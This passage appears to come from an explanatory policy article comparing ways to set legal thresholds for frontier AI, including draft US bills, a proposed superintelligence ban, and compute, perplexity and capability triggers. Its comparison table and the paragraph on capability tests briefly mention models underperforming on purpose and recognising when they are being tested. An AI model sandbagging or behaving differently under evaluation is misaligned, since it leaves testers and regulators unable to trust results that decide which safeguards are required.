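Other drafts combine the two triggers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a discussion draft covering companies that have at least $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a frontier model. The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this bill sets duties according to what a system can do and requires review by independent verifiers.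 The bill would also override state frontier laws for three years, which could remove the staged duties that California, New York and Illinois have built up. In September, Jay Obernolte, who helped write the draft, was hoping for a hearing in November.

Ball's disclosure rule would be binding, but any safety goal in the published plan would be advisory. Such reporting can reveal problems early, as METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports did. Liability applies only after harm, when a payment may be useless. Amodei agrees that the law should keep liability, but argues that it is not enough on its own and that complying with safety rules shouldn't protect a company from it.

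Another alternative to thresholds is to strengthen society's defences, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. This avoids having to predict which model will be dangerous. Scher and colleagues support such work but think it is not enough, because some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always cost less than defending against them. Even where defences eventually work, attackers may have the new tools first.

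### A permanent ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

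The ban has no graded steps before it, so much depends on where its threshold falls. Developers, regulators and courts could disagree about whether models already on sale match people across "a broad range" of tasks. The severity of the penalties may also make them harder to use, as the EPA found with its building ban. A prosecutor would have to be very sure of the definition before trying to close one of the largest companies in the country, and a company near the threshold has a strong incentive to argue that it is below it.

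The bill does contain one intermediate measure, a pause on the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, developers would need approval to deploy such systems. Late rules would prolong the pause, so companies would want the department to finish. This is the reverse of the incentive in the Commission's proposal to tie the EU's high-risk duties to the readiness of standards. Companies could also press Congress to end the pause early. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

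### What a threshold should measure

| Trigger | Easiest way round it | How it ages | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Copy a larger model's answers; use more compute after training | Better methods reach the same ability with less | Inspectors with access to chips and records |
| Shares of compute | Disguise research as customer work; stockpile data | Total compute grows, so a fixed share buys more research | Auditors inside the company |
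| Capability tests | Make the model underperform | Models outgrow the tests | Testers with access to unreleased models |
| Perplexity | Choose favourable text; improve the model after its first training | Small gains may come to mean large jumps | The developer, until companies share a test |
| Safety or risk | Persuade the assessors | Assessors can update it | Experts with almost full access |
| Company spending or revenue | Stay small or split the company | A good model gets cheaper to build | Financial auditors |

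Compute is the easiest measure to count. That makes it the natural choice for a treaty between rivals, since each government has to check the other without trusting the other's companies. It is also the least direct measure of danger. Scher and colleagues set their limits very low partly because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

The AI Futures Project's floors control how companies use their chips, but fast growth in the number of chips would weaken their effect. A developer that had to cut the share of its chips used to build new models from half to 5% would have a tenth as many for that work. If its stock of chips then grew as fast as the compute used for leading models has grown, about tenfold in 20 months, it would have as many chips for that work as before the cut by the end of that time. The government would need to lower the 5% regularly to keep the same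 effect.

Unlike compute, perplexity improves when training methods improve. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, preferred it for that reason. But it measures only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, although later training made GPT-5.2 far more capable. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

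Pachocki admits this weakness and several others. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Text is also partly unpredictable, so there is a best possible score, which nobody knows. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore become too far apart when the danger was greatest, the same fault as back-loading.

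Capability tests measure what people fear most directly, but they go out of date. According to Pachocki, models had largely mastered the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make a low score less reassuring. Amodei's plan combines a capability threshold with a safety threshold, so an error in either could let a dangerous model through. If a test missed an ability, the matching safeguard would never become compulsory.

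Safety thresholds address the danger more directly than compute rules and can adapt to new methods, but they depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project warns that companies will press assessors to find their systems safe, and that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute rules are harder to abuse because they apply equally to everyone and a false compute count is easier to expose.

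### The objection about China

The most common argument against binding American limits is that Chinese developers would overtake American ones while they waited. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after a pause by the United States alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks catching up would take about a year if American companies halted. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American models and use American methods, so a halt would slow them down too.

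Both estimates suggest that the United States could slow down for a short time without using up its lead. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait added 45 days of delay with each generation, so three generations would use up a four-month lead unless Chinese developers also slowed. If the new model speeds up research by only 20%, the same lead would last eight generations.

Going faster doesn't necessarily protect the lead either. American companies can't yet reliably keep state-backed thieves out, so a Chinese developer could obtain a powerful new model soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could produce a larger lead later. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

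The same group would let the United States speed up again if China was about to take the lead, and would relax its risk cap if China accelerated. This makes the plan easier for lawmakers to accept, but it gives companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. It also repeats the problem with Anthropic's old policy, which allowed exceptions when rivals were close. An agreement with China would remove that reason for exceptions. Scher and colleagues say such an agreement would not be enough without other countries, because the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

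### Rules that suit the largest companies

Incumbents could also use the rules to protect themselves. Cato notes that smaller companies had no say in the White House accord, which the signatories wrote and which courts may later treat as the industry standard. An expensive audit is also a heavier burden for a company with 50 employees than for Google. A high revenue or spending threshold would spare small companies that cost.

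Safety campaigners have the opposite worry, that large companies will shape the rules so they can carry on. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, and that Amodei's plan could give dangerous development "a stamp of approval". Their objection also applies to their own group's risk cap, which depends on outside experts to make such judgements. It is much weaker against the compute floors and the nine-month lag, which require no forecast of danger.

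Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill it has supported would override some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. On state laws, Amodei replies that a federal law should be a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also accepts that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, and Bullock suggests testing this by writing a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

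### Agreements between competitors

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and a joint limit on new models could look very much like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that some kinds of coordination on pacing would be "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI argues that shared standards are necessary because a cautious company otherwise loses ground to its rivals. Neither argument settles whether a particular agreement would be lawful. The White House accord creates no new law, so a presidential signature doesn't clearly protect companies that later agree on a common limit.

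A binding rule largely avoids this difficulty, because each company obeys the government and needs no agreement with its competitors. It also deals with defection, whereas the AI Futures Project points out that any company could abandon a voluntary arrangement and restart the race. A voluntary arrangement that is legal but unenforceable would therefore have the same problem as Anthropic's pause commitment.
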